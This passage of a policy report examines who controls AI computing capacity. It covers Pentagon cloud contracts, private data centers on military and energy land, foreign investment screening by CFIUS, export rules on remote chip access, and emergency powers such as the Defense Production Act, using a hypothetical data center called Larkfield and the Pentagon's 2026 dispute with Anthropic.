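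The world total is the least certain of these assumptions. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, Amazon's share would be nearly 4%. Even so, Amazon has promised far more to a single AI lab, Anthropic, in a deal for up to 5 GW.

### What does a $9 billion contract buy?

The Pentagon buys much of its cloud computing through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which it awarded in December 2022. According to ITPro's *Tech giants to share $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract*, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the contract, which runs until 2028. The military may order up to $9 billion in services, but under an indefinite-quantity contract the customer guarantees only a small minimum and orders the rest as needed, so the ceiling doesn't measure capacity. Orders also buy services in cloud regions the companies already run, so adding the contract's capacity to that of the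 regions would count the same chips twice.

AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* reports more than 200 orders so far. It gives their total value as just over $7 million, which must be a mistake, because one order alone is worth $398 million. Most of the work is at two security levels, one for secret data and one for sensitive unclassified data.

The $398 million order is for the Missile Defense Agency. OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026) lists a term of two and a half years, or $159 million a year. OpenAI's reported cloud spending in 2025 was roughly $13 billion per gigawatt of its average capacity that year. At that price, the agency could rent 12 MW, but only if it spent all the money on AI chips and none on storage or ordinary servers. The contract's full $9 billion would rent Amazon's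 planned 1.3 GW for about six months.

In September 2026, the Pentagon requested offers for the core part of a successor, the Unified Cloud Marketplace. Edwards (2026), in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*, puts its potential value at $21.6 billion, enough to pay for about 15 months of 1.3 GW of capacity. According to the notice published by FedOps, further contracts will cover smaller infrastructure providers and software companies. The Pentagon's cloud contracts alone therefore can't support Amazon's plan. The intelligence agencies buy separately, through a 2020 CIA contract with five companies that is reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars. Amazon committed only to "up to" $50 billion, so the final amount could be lower.

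The joint contract's terms divide control in an unusual way. Under the Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* (2023), the company supplies the buildings, equipment and staff, and the government may not supervise those staff. But the government can:

- inspect the company's facilities, records and systems
- ask the company to remove a worker who breaks its policies or conflicts with its interests, even one with a valid clearance
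- send approved teams to attack the cloud, as a hostile state might, at times and places of its choosing
- decide on its own whether to extend the contract.

The Pentagon has the right to inspect and to exclude people, but the company still runs the control plane. A commercial customer like Larkfield's lab would rarely get such rights.

### Private data centers on federal land

The largest figures associated with the US government come from land leases, which give it the least computing. On five Air Force bases, private companies would finance, own and run data centers, mainly for commercial customers. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* neither requires nor guarantees any military use. The Air Force would receive rent in cash or in kind. If a developer builds a dedicated power source, the base would also get first refusal on that power during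 a grid outage. The base would try to move its fence so that data center staff don't have to go through base security.

In March 2026, the Army picked the investment firm Carlyle for exclusive talks about a data center at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne for one in Utah. Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* reports that the leases would run for 50 years and give the Army a percentage of each site's capacity without investing directly. Carlyle would use most of the Fort Bliss site, and the military would get a more secure portion, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

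Army officials hoped for 100 MW at Fort Bliss by the end of 2027 and 3 GW by 2029. The money reported so far, about $2 billion for each Army site, falls well short of that. At Epoch AI's prices, it would pay for about 53 MW with servers, or 170 MW of empty buildings. In late May the two sides apparently hadn't signed a term sheet, and the Army hadn't finished assessing the risk of an attack on the site, as the local member of Congress, Escobar (2026), complained in a letter to the Army secretary.

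The Army nonetheless offered land at nine more bases in November 2026. It will consider power plants with or without data centers, but not data centers alone, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). Bids close on January 18, 2027. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that developers must be able to power the base for 14 days if the grid fails. This requirement gives the Army a claim on electricity rather than on chips, although a long outage could force a data center to choose between powering the base and running its chips.

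The Department of Energy has the biggest sites. It is leasing land at Portsmouth, Ohio, where the government once enriched uranium, to an affiliate of SB Energy, a SoftBank company, for a 10 GW campus (Department of Energy, 2026). SB Energy broke ground in March 2026. The investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8 GW campus at Paducah, Kentucky, which is expected to be completed in 2031 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). The department also solicited proposals for a third site, Oak Ridge, but is not accepting them, Pounds reported in August in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

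Portsmouth, Paducah and Fort Bliss total nearly 15 GW, more than 11 times Amazon's plan. In its announcements, the Energy Department doesn't reserve any computing for the government at its two sites, Portsmouth and Paducah. Its position there resembles that of Larkfield's land company.

### Why public counts miss secret work

The chips in Amazon's secret regions should already be in Epoch AI's count by owner, as part of Amazon's share. Government-owned machines fall into the "everyone else" group. But the count by user has no line for the Pentagon or the CIA.

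Outsiders would struggle to estimate how much compute defense and intelligence agencies use in secret. The joint contract forbids the cloud companies to disclose nonpublic information about the Pentagon's data processing, even if it is unclassified. OrangeSlices AI notes that the Pentagon withholds the details of new awards for up to 90 days, and intelligence agencies publish much less. Secret use is not zero, but Amazon's plan suggests that it is at most a few percent of world compute, unless other companies have built far more without announcing it.

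### Could either side manage without the other?

The government would find it hard to run a classified region without the company that owns it, because the company's engineers keep the machines working around the clock and write the software that manages them. Changing providers is possible in principle, since four companies hold the joint contract, but only Amazon bid for the missile defense order. A single order is weak evidence, but it fits the usual pattern that moving a large system to another cloud costs too much to be worthwhile. Owning the hardware removes only part of this dependence, because El Capitan and the newer Energy Department machines all use AMD or Nvidia chips.

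Models seem easier to replace than the data centers they run on. After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off the company's models by October 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It could do that without giving up the data centers.

The companies depend on the government for permission and for orders. A provider needs a top-secret clearance for its facilities before it can win the joint contract, and its staff need clearances to work on classified systems. The provider also carries most of the financial risk. If agencies order less than Amazon expects, the classified part of its $50 billion investment will sit idle, because commercial customers can't use it. Amazon could absorb such a loss. Losing clearances would hurt Leidos much more than Amazon, because Leidos earns most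 of its revenue from the US government.

The government has the most freedom where it legally owns the computers. In 2007, for example, it replaced the organization that managed Lawrence Livermore without moving the laboratory's supercomputers.

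## What control do foreign investors and customers gain, and how do states limit it?

A government that owns a supercomputer can replace its operator, but a foreign government that invests in an American AI company usually gets much less control. If a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) bought the pension fund's shares at Larkfield, it would own 80% of the company that holds title to the chips. Those shares carry no votes, so the sovereign wealth fund could not stop a computing job or replace a director.

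### Rights that turn money into influence

Investors gain influence through the rights they negotiate alongside their shares. A board seat brings a vote on budgets, managers and large contracts, while a board observer hears the same discussions but cannot vote. An investor may also get vetoes and information rights, which can cover anything from quarterly accounts to the design of a cluster. A state investor that wants its own AI capacity might value reserved compute more than any of these rights, because it would then have a customer's claim to use the machines. It might also ask the company to build its next campus in the state's own territory, under the state's authority.

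Large stakes can come with few of these rights. In 2024 a subsidiary of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, agreed to buy nearly $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX. CNBC reported that the shares carried no voting rights. The same year, Mubadala's asset management arm completed its purchase of 68% of the investment firm Fortress, whose managers kept the right to appoint most of the board.

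An investor without formal rights can still have influence if the company expects to need more money. In July 2025 *Wired* published a message in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the prospect of future funding could give Gulf investors some soft power. He favored taking their money anyway and refusing any conditions they attached.

### What the sovereign funds have disclosed

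Mubadala and the Emirati technology group G42 founded MGX, an AI investment company, in 2024. MGX was one of four initial equity investors in Stargate, reportedly for about $7 billion. Since Stargate covers several projects with different owners, it isn't clear which company's shares MGX would hold.

In October 2025, a group including MGX, BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy all of Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Aligned owns the land under Fluidstack's Abernathy site, so the purchase would give MGX an indirect interest in the land beneath Anthropic's chips. Aligned's owners could have more influence at the data centers Aligned runs elsewhere, including over expansion and the choice of tenants.

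Mubadala's investment in Crusoe links it more directly to the hardware, because Crusoe operates the buildings at Abilene. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) have invested in Anthropic.

| Investment | What the announcement disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| MGX in Stargate | One of four initial equity investors | Its share, votes, vetoes and any claim on compute |
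| MGX in Aligned | Part of the group buying the whole company | How the buyers divide votes and board seats |
| Mubadala in Crusoe | Co-leader of a $1.38 billion funding round in October 2025 | Board or observer seats, vetoes and information rights |
| GIC in Anthropic | Co-leader of a $30 billion round in February 2026 | Information rights and any limits on them |
| QIA in Anthropic | Participation in the same round | The same |

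None of these announcements gives the fund a right to choose which computing jobs run. They don't rule out the fund influencing a company's plans, and the government conditions that might limit such influence are usually secret.

### When does the US government count a stake as control?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign deals for risks to national security. It can approve a deal, negotiate conditions or refer it to the president, who can block it or order the investor to sell.

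CFIUS has no minimum percentage for control. The federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR) defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" at a company, even if the investor never uses it. In one of its examples, a 9% stake counts as control because it comes with vetoes over important matters. Standard protections for small shareholders, such as a veto over selling the entire company, don't amount to control on their own.

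Since February 2020, CFIUS has also been able to review some stakes that fall short of control. According to the rule's text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, these stakes must give the investor at least one of the following:

- access to important technical information that isn't public
- a board or observer seat, or the right to nominate a director
- involvement in certain major decisions beyond voting its shares.

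This extension covers only companies that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A data center isn't automatically on the infrastructure list unless it is at the landing point of an undersea cable. CFIUS defines critical technologies by reference to export controls, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department deleted the export classification for AI model weights. An AI lab's weights alone may therefore no longer bring it under the extension.

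Sovereign funds often invest through funds that others manage. Another section of the regulations in eCFR treats such an investor as passive only if, among other conditions, it can't control the fund's investments, dismiss the manager on its own or see sensitive technical information through an advisory committee. A sovereign fund that only invests in one of Blue Owl's funds could probably meet these conditions. MGX would find that harder at Aligned because it is a founding partner in the buying group and also invests directly.

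CFIUS also has a gap for new data centers built on empty land. A foreign investor that builds one hasn't bought an American business, so CFIUS normally has jurisdiction only if the land is near a military base or another sensitive site.

### What a mitigation agreement changes

A mitigation agreement is a set of binding conditions that a government places on a foreign investment to limit the investor's access or influence. Suppose a sovereign fund wants 30% of Larkfield's neocloud and a board seat. CFIUS might worry that the fund could learn who uses the machines or get an administrator's account.

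The agreement could require the fund to let US citizens vote its shares as proxies, or restrict the board to US citizens and add a government-approved security director. It could also bar the fund's staff from the data halls and the control plane. An independent monitor would watch for breaches, and an auditor would check the records each year. The fund would still receive dividends and could sell its shares at a profit, but it would lose most of the operational influence the deal might have given it.

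CFIUS has used all these types of measure, and it can also limit where equipment is located or guarantee supply to the government. Its annual report for 2025 lists mitigation measures or conditions for 25 of the year's notices (full filings), about 12%. CFIUS cleared 15 notices, or 7%, with mitigation agreements. *CFIUS Annual Report 2026*, an analysis by the law firm Dechert, gives comparable shares of about 14% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 8% in 2024. The decline began before President Trump returned to office, and the firm cautions that the figures don't establish its cause.

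Investors from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) filed 61 notices with CFIUS from 2023 to 2025, more than investors from any other country except China. Singapore accounted for 43, Saudi Arabia for 10 and Qatar for 5. These totals cover every industry and include some deals that the parties withdrew and refiled. The law requires CFIUS to keep even the existence of a filing confidential, with few exceptions, so outsiders cannot tell which notices, if any, covered deals by MGX or GIC.

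### Can CFIUS tell whether investors comply?

CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions at the end of 2025. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, enough to cover at most 17% of these at one agreement per visit. *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, an alert by the law firm Wiley (2026), notes that site visits fell by nearly half and that the committee disclosed no civil penalties. The agencies did find violations. A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* contrasts the apparent lack of penalties with 2024, when CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against the phone company T-Mobile. T-Mobile, whose majority owner is German, had failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and had not reported some incidents promptly.

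Visits are only part of the monitoring, because companies must also report violations and many have monitors or security officers on site. CFIUS can also reopen a cleared deal after a material violation, which gives a large investor a strong reason to comply.

Mitigation probably works best for rights that leave records. An auditor can check who sits on the board, whose badge opens the doors and which accounts can reach the control plane. The auditor would find it much harder to detect a director passing on a customer's plans in conversation, or a company trying to please an investor it hopes will fund the next campus. DLA Piper (2026) similarly warns that some concerns may be too difficult to monitor for an agreement to resolve. In 2025, companies abandoned seven deals after CFIUS either found no adequate conditions or proposed conditions they rejected.

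A February 2025 White House policy could make long-term monitoring less common because it favors actions that a company can complete within a set time over open-ended obligations. A requirement to sell a subsidiary or separate two networks fits that preference, but a ban on an investor entering the data halls has to last as long as the investor keeps its stake.

### The fast track for known investors

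The Treasury is also developing a Known Investor Program for investors from allied and partner countries. Frequent investors would submit detailed information about themselves in advance so that CFIUS could review their later deals faster. To qualify, they would need a history of CFIUS filings, a clean compliance record and limited ties to adversary countries, according to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*.

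The US fast-track program for foreign investment began as a pilot in 2025. In September, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that the full program should start in 2027. Gulf funds have the necessary filing history, but their ties to Chinese companies could count against them.

Even investors from allied countries may have owners elsewhere. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a German drug company's proposed purchase of another German company with operations in the United States. CFIUS flagged the deal because a Chinese investment firm owned the buyer. A fast track would have to include a new ownership check whenever ownership changed, because an investor could pass the initial check and later come under different control.

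### How the British test differs

Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, British and foreign buyers alike must notify the government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in certain companies in sensitive sectors, which include AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure. This fixed threshold makes it easier for buyers to know when to notify than CFIUS's broad definition of control does. Ministers can also call in smaller stakes for review if they bring "material influence" over a company's policy.

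The British law also covers assets, and acquiring the right to use an asset or direct its use can count as gaining control of it. Leasing a data hall could therefore fall within the law even if the tenant bought no shares, though ministers would need to suspect a risk to national security. The government must publish a notice when it imposes final conditions or blocks a deal. These notices omit sensitive details, but they let outsiders learn more about British decisions than about most CFIUS agreements.

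### American chips in the Gulf

Investment screening covers foreign money coming into a country. For American chips going abroad, the US government relies mainly on export licenses and their conditions. The November 2026 rule keeps a license requirement for groups of countries that include the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

G42 is building Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW cluster on a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also chairs MGX and is the UAE's national security adviser, so the builder has unusually close ties to the host state. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to conditions that included security and reporting requirements. Each company's limit is nearly 90,000 H100e, which is less than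 Larkfield has.

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns most of Humain, which plans to run its own data centers and build more than 500 MW of capacity for xAI. Humain also invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought xAI, so Humain can be a shareholder in its own tenant.

In Microsoft's arrangement with G42, the foreign investor is American. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 gave security assurances in an agreement that the two companies developed with their governments, and it committed to removing Chinese equipment from its systems. Microsoft could seek financial penalties for a breach through arbitration in London, Reuters reported in May 2024, but penalties wouldn't recover a copied model.

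| Capacity | Who owns it | Who operates it | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42's side owns the campus; the companies haven't fully explained who owns the chips | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI and its customers; the published terms don't fully divide the capacity |
| Microsoft's cloud in the UAE | Microsoft owns its chips; a G42 affiliate supplies some buildings | Microsoft | Microsoft and its cloud customers |
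| Humain | Humain, with partners at some sites | Humain or its partners | Saudi customers and foreign companies such as xAI |

Whatever these agreements promise, the host state has police, courts and authority over the power supply. It could cut power to a campus, refuse visas to the operator's engineers or order a local company to let officials in. It could also seize the site, though it would get little use from a model whose owner had encrypted the weights and kept the keys abroad. The United States could respond by refusing further chips, and the operators could withdraw staff and software support. These threats matter most while the host wants to expand, and would matter less to a state that already had enough chips and engineers who could run them.

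### Chinese labs as customers

A Chinese lab can use advanced Nvidia chips without owning any. In November 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. An Indonesian telecom company bought the servers, put them in a Jakarta data center, and rented them to INF Tech.

US rules had covered part of this problem since November 2023 by requiring a license for chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer was a subsidiary in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirmed this in guidance on May 31, 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the guidance addressed whether Chinese companies with operations in places such as Malaysia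 could acquire the chips. Holland & Knight (2026) note that it also let genuine data center operators keep using equipment they already had, at least temporarily. But INF Tech was a tenant, and the telecom company that owned the chips wasn't Chinese.

Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, whether advanced chips need an export license can depend on who uses the data center's compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporting or transferring the chips now requires a license if the exporter knows they will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

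Compute becomes significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units

so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100e

The threshold is about 0.6% of Larkfield's compute, or 300 GB200s. If INF Tech's chips were GB200s, they came to about 5,800 H100e, nearly eight times the threshold. The threshold applies to a single data center or several linked ones, so an operator can't avoid it by putting 500 H100e in each of two sites that work as one system.

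The rule also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. The exemption covers only these country requirements, so ownership alone isn't enough to avoid a license. An American cloud company in Malaysia that rented 1,000 H100e to a Chinese lab would apparently still need a license under the separate test for customers.

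The customer test also applies if the chips' use changes later. A Malaysian operator could import chips for local customers, then need a license before giving a Chinese lab access above the threshold. Data centers that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may dispute whether they broke the rules.

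The US government already applies a similar principle to some chips inside China, limiting whom their lawful owners can rent them to. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes a January rule that requires Chinese buyers of certain licensed chips to screen their own customers and prevent barred users from gaining remote access.

These rules are harder to monitor than a ban on shipments. An operator has to identify its customer's ultimate parent and add up the compute it supplies across linked sites. A Chinese lab could rent through a reseller in Singapore without the operator knowing who was behind the account. American officials can inspect a data center in Virginia much more easily than one in Johor, where they need cooperation from the operator or the Malaysian government. The threat of losing access to future chips should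 encourage that cooperation, particularly from large operators, but a small company set up for a single Chinese customer may not care about buying more.

The rule's exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts or products people see, could also complicate inspections. ByteDance, for example, uses such systems in its video apps and also trains language models. The same chips can do both, so an inspector may need to know what the customer is running as well as who the customer is.

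## What can a government take over in an emergency?

Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the US government can place orders that take priority over those of customers who already have contracts. Congress passed the act in 1950 for the Korean War. It also let the president requisition property until 1953, when Congress let that power expire. The remaining powers can give the government a great deal of operational control over a company's machines without making it their nominal owner.

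### What the Defense Production Act allows

Agencies mostly use the Defense Production Act to get priority from suppliers, who must fill government-backed "rated orders" before their ordinary commercial orders. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that rated orders are routine in defense procurement, including for software and IT services. To keep suppliers from refusing, the section of the act that authorizes this priority also lets the president require any company he finds capable to accept and perform a contract.

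Allocation goes further by letting the president divide up materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense needs. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. Rozenshtein cites the former military appeals judge James Baker, who found that presidents have barely used allocation since. The regulations provide for three kinds of allocation order. With these, the government could make a cloud company hold back a fifth of its machines for future rated orders, direct it to serve or refuse a particular user, or cap the compute that anyone may use for a given purpose. No administration appears to have tried any of these orders on compute.

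The act requires the president to make two extra findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market: that the material is scarce and essential, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as required for all priority orders, but the act's wording is narrower, so an order for one cluster probably wouldn't require them.

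The financial powers in Title III of the Defense Production Act let the government offer companies loans, loan guarantees, grants and purchase commitments to expand production, but not take anything from them. Title VII adds milder powers. President Biden used one in 2023 to require AI companies to report on their training runs. President Trump used another in June 2026 to let munitions makers form voluntary agreements, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026).

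As of December 5, 2026, the Defense Production Act is in force, but most of it expires on December 11. The U.S. Congress moved the date from September 30 in a stopgap spending law. The act previously lapsed in October and November 2025. A few provisions have no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. One of them protects suppliers who break other contracts to comply with the act.

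### What the April 2026 determinations cover

On April 20, 2026, Trump issued five determinations that let the Energy Department give financial support to the electricity grid, natural gas, coal, petroleum and "large-scale energy and energy-related infrastructure". The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play* describes the last category as a catch-all for other energy projects. Funding in that category might help pay for a power plant beside a data center. None of the five determinations gives the government a claim on chips or priority access to compute.

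They also didn't come with money. The Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion of DPA funding for 2027, but $30 billion of that depends on a separate budget bill. Actual spending has been much smaller. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries.

Two executive orders on energy matter more for control. A March order let the Energy Department use the act's compulsory powers for energy supplies. A September order let the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). These powers could affect a data center through its suppliers. If the government put a utility first in line for scarce transformers, a developer waiting for the same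 equipment might lose months without receiving any order itself.

### A rated order for half of Larkfield

Suppose the Pentagon wants half of Larkfield for six months. The lab has rented the whole site for $150 million a month. The Pentagon's order goes to the neocloud, because the neocloud sells computing. The landlord and the leasing company that holds title to the chips don't receive orders.

The neocloud normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject the order, depending on the order's rating. It can't refuse on the grounds that its machines are already rented, since the regulations say that a conflict with unrated orders isn't a sufficient reason. It could refuse if the Pentagon rejected its regular terms of sale or wanted a service it doesn't provide. A neocloud that only rents out whole sites for years at a time might argue that renting out half a site for six months is a different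 service. The Commerce Department, which runs the priority system, can overrule that objection.

Once the neocloud accepts the order, it takes 62,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity away from the lab. It is not allowed to charge the Pentagon more than it charges comparable customers, so the price is about $75 million a month.

| Party | What changes | What it can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | It gets 62,000 H100e and pays $75 million a month | A court order if the neocloud refuses |
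| Neocloud | The same income now comes from two customers | Its regular price, and protection from the lab's claims for damages |
| AI lab | It loses half its machines | Probably a lower bill, depending on its contract |
| Leasing company | Nothing, while the neocloud keeps paying | Its usual payments |
| Landlord | Nothing, while the neocloud keeps paying | Its usual rent |
| Lenders | The government now supplies half the income behind their loan | Any consent rights in the loan agreement |

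The lab bears most of the loss. If it can find replacement machines but they cost 50% more, it pays an extra $37.5 million a month, or $225 million over the six months. It can't recover that from the neocloud, because the act protects anyone who complies with an order from damages or penalties, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protection doesn't entitle the neocloud to keep charging for machines it has taken away, so whether it can do so depends on the contract.

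The act gives suppliers such as the neocloud a defense against lawsuits but doesn't make the government cover their costs. The Supreme Court held this in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), after makers of the herbicide Agent Orange settled with veterans and wanted the government to reimburse them. If the lab used the disruption as grounds to end its whole contract, the neocloud would lose half its income and have no obvious claim against the Pentagon for the loss.

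Lenders might welcome the government as a customer because its credit is excellent, but a six-month order doesn't replace a multi-year contract. Under terms like those of CoreWeave's May loan, the end of a customer contract can put the borrower in default. It is unclear whether a lender that then calls in its loan would be imposing a "penalty" that the act forbids.

The lab could also seek compensation from the government for taking its property. Two Supreme Court cases reached opposite results. In *Omnia* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a customer lost a contract to buy some of it cheaply. The Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, and owed the customer nothing. In *International Paper* (1931), the government had requisitioned a power company's electricity, which cut off water that a paper mill had a right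 to draw under a lease. The Court held that the government had taken the mill's property.

A lab that buys capacity from a pool looks like the steel customer. Larkfield's lab rents specific machines, so it could argue that it is more like the paper mill, although the neocloud possesses the servers. Whether a displaced lab gets paid could therefore depend on whether it has a lease or a cloud service contract.

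### What the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic

The government has come close to using the act on an AI lab, although it wanted a model rather than hardware. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company kept terms that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

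Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, gave him three days to accept the new terms, and threatened to invoke the DPA if Anthropic refused. Other leading labs had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had done so for classified work too. Anthropic refused on February 26.

Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead of carrying out the threat to compel access to Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, dates his formal finding that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" to March 3. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation also stopped contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats contradicted each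 other, since the government could hardly call Claude a danger to its systems while also treating it as essential enough to justify compelling access.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The majority said the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

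The exclusion still stands, but on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

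In these actions, the Pentagon used its power as a customer. This affected Anthropic's sales but did not take away any of its chips or other compute.

### Could the act compel a lab?

Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have made. The milder one was for Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this is the same model with the same weights on different terms, and that the allocation power expressly lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody a version without them. The regulations let a company reject a rated order for "a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein finds neither argument decisive, but thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

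The other possible demand, to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions, looks much more like ordering a new product. Some agencies believe the act lets them order new products, but Baker argues that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. Courts have also grown skeptical of presidents who claim vast powers under ambiguous laws. The government's best reply is that the act defines services to include the development of critical technology.

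In a similar dispute in 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone. But the FBI was relying on a law that only fills procedural gaps, while the DPA is meant for compelling companies. Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question, because Anthropic could argue that the government was making it express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has protected some choices that platforms make with algorithms, but it hasn't decided whether that protection covers training a model.

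A demand for machines avoids most of these objections. A neocloud rents out GPUs as its ordinary business, and an order for them doesn't require it to design or express anything. Compute is therefore easier to demand under the act than a lab's model, even though the government may want the model.

### Four other emergency laws

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president act against an unusual threat that comes largely from outside the United States. After declaring an emergency, he can block or direct dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has any interest. If a sovereign wealth fund owned shares in Larkfield's leasing company, the government could freeze those shares and might claim power over the chips too. Without a foreign interest, the law gives the president little power. It allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after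 an attack, and only from foreigners the president links to them. The Supreme Court ruled in early 2026 that IEEPA doesn't authorize tariffs, which suggests it would also resist letting the president use the law to run domestic data centers.

Section 706 of the Communications Act is closer to a takeover power. When the president proclaims a war or threat of war, he can close facilities for wire communication or let a government department use and control them, with compensation to the owners. The definition of wire communication covers equipment and services "incidental to" sending signals, which easily includes Larkfield's fiber links and routers. The chips are harder to include because they mostly do calculations rather than send signals. Still, a government that controlled the links could cut the site off from its users.

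Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order power companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity in an emergency. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department used it to let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers. Such an order can change where electricity goes, but it doesn't give anyone the right to run computing jobs on a data center's chips.

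The selective service law, best known for the military draft, gives the government its most direct power to seize a plant. The president can place a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. If the company refuses or fails to fill the order, the government may take immediate possession of the plant and operate it, paying fair compensation. The phrase "articles or materials" covers the output of a server factory, but Larkfield sells computing time, which is a service, so the government would have to argue that a trained model is an article the site produces. No court appears to have considered that argument.

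### Seizure without a statute

In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He relied on his general powers as president. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that he needed authority from Congress. At the time, the selective service law and the original Defense Production Act (DPA) allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it hadn't met them.

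Courts now usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, less certain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. A president who seized Larkfield today on his own authority would probably be in the weakest position, because Congress once gave presidents a requisition power in the DPA and then let it end.

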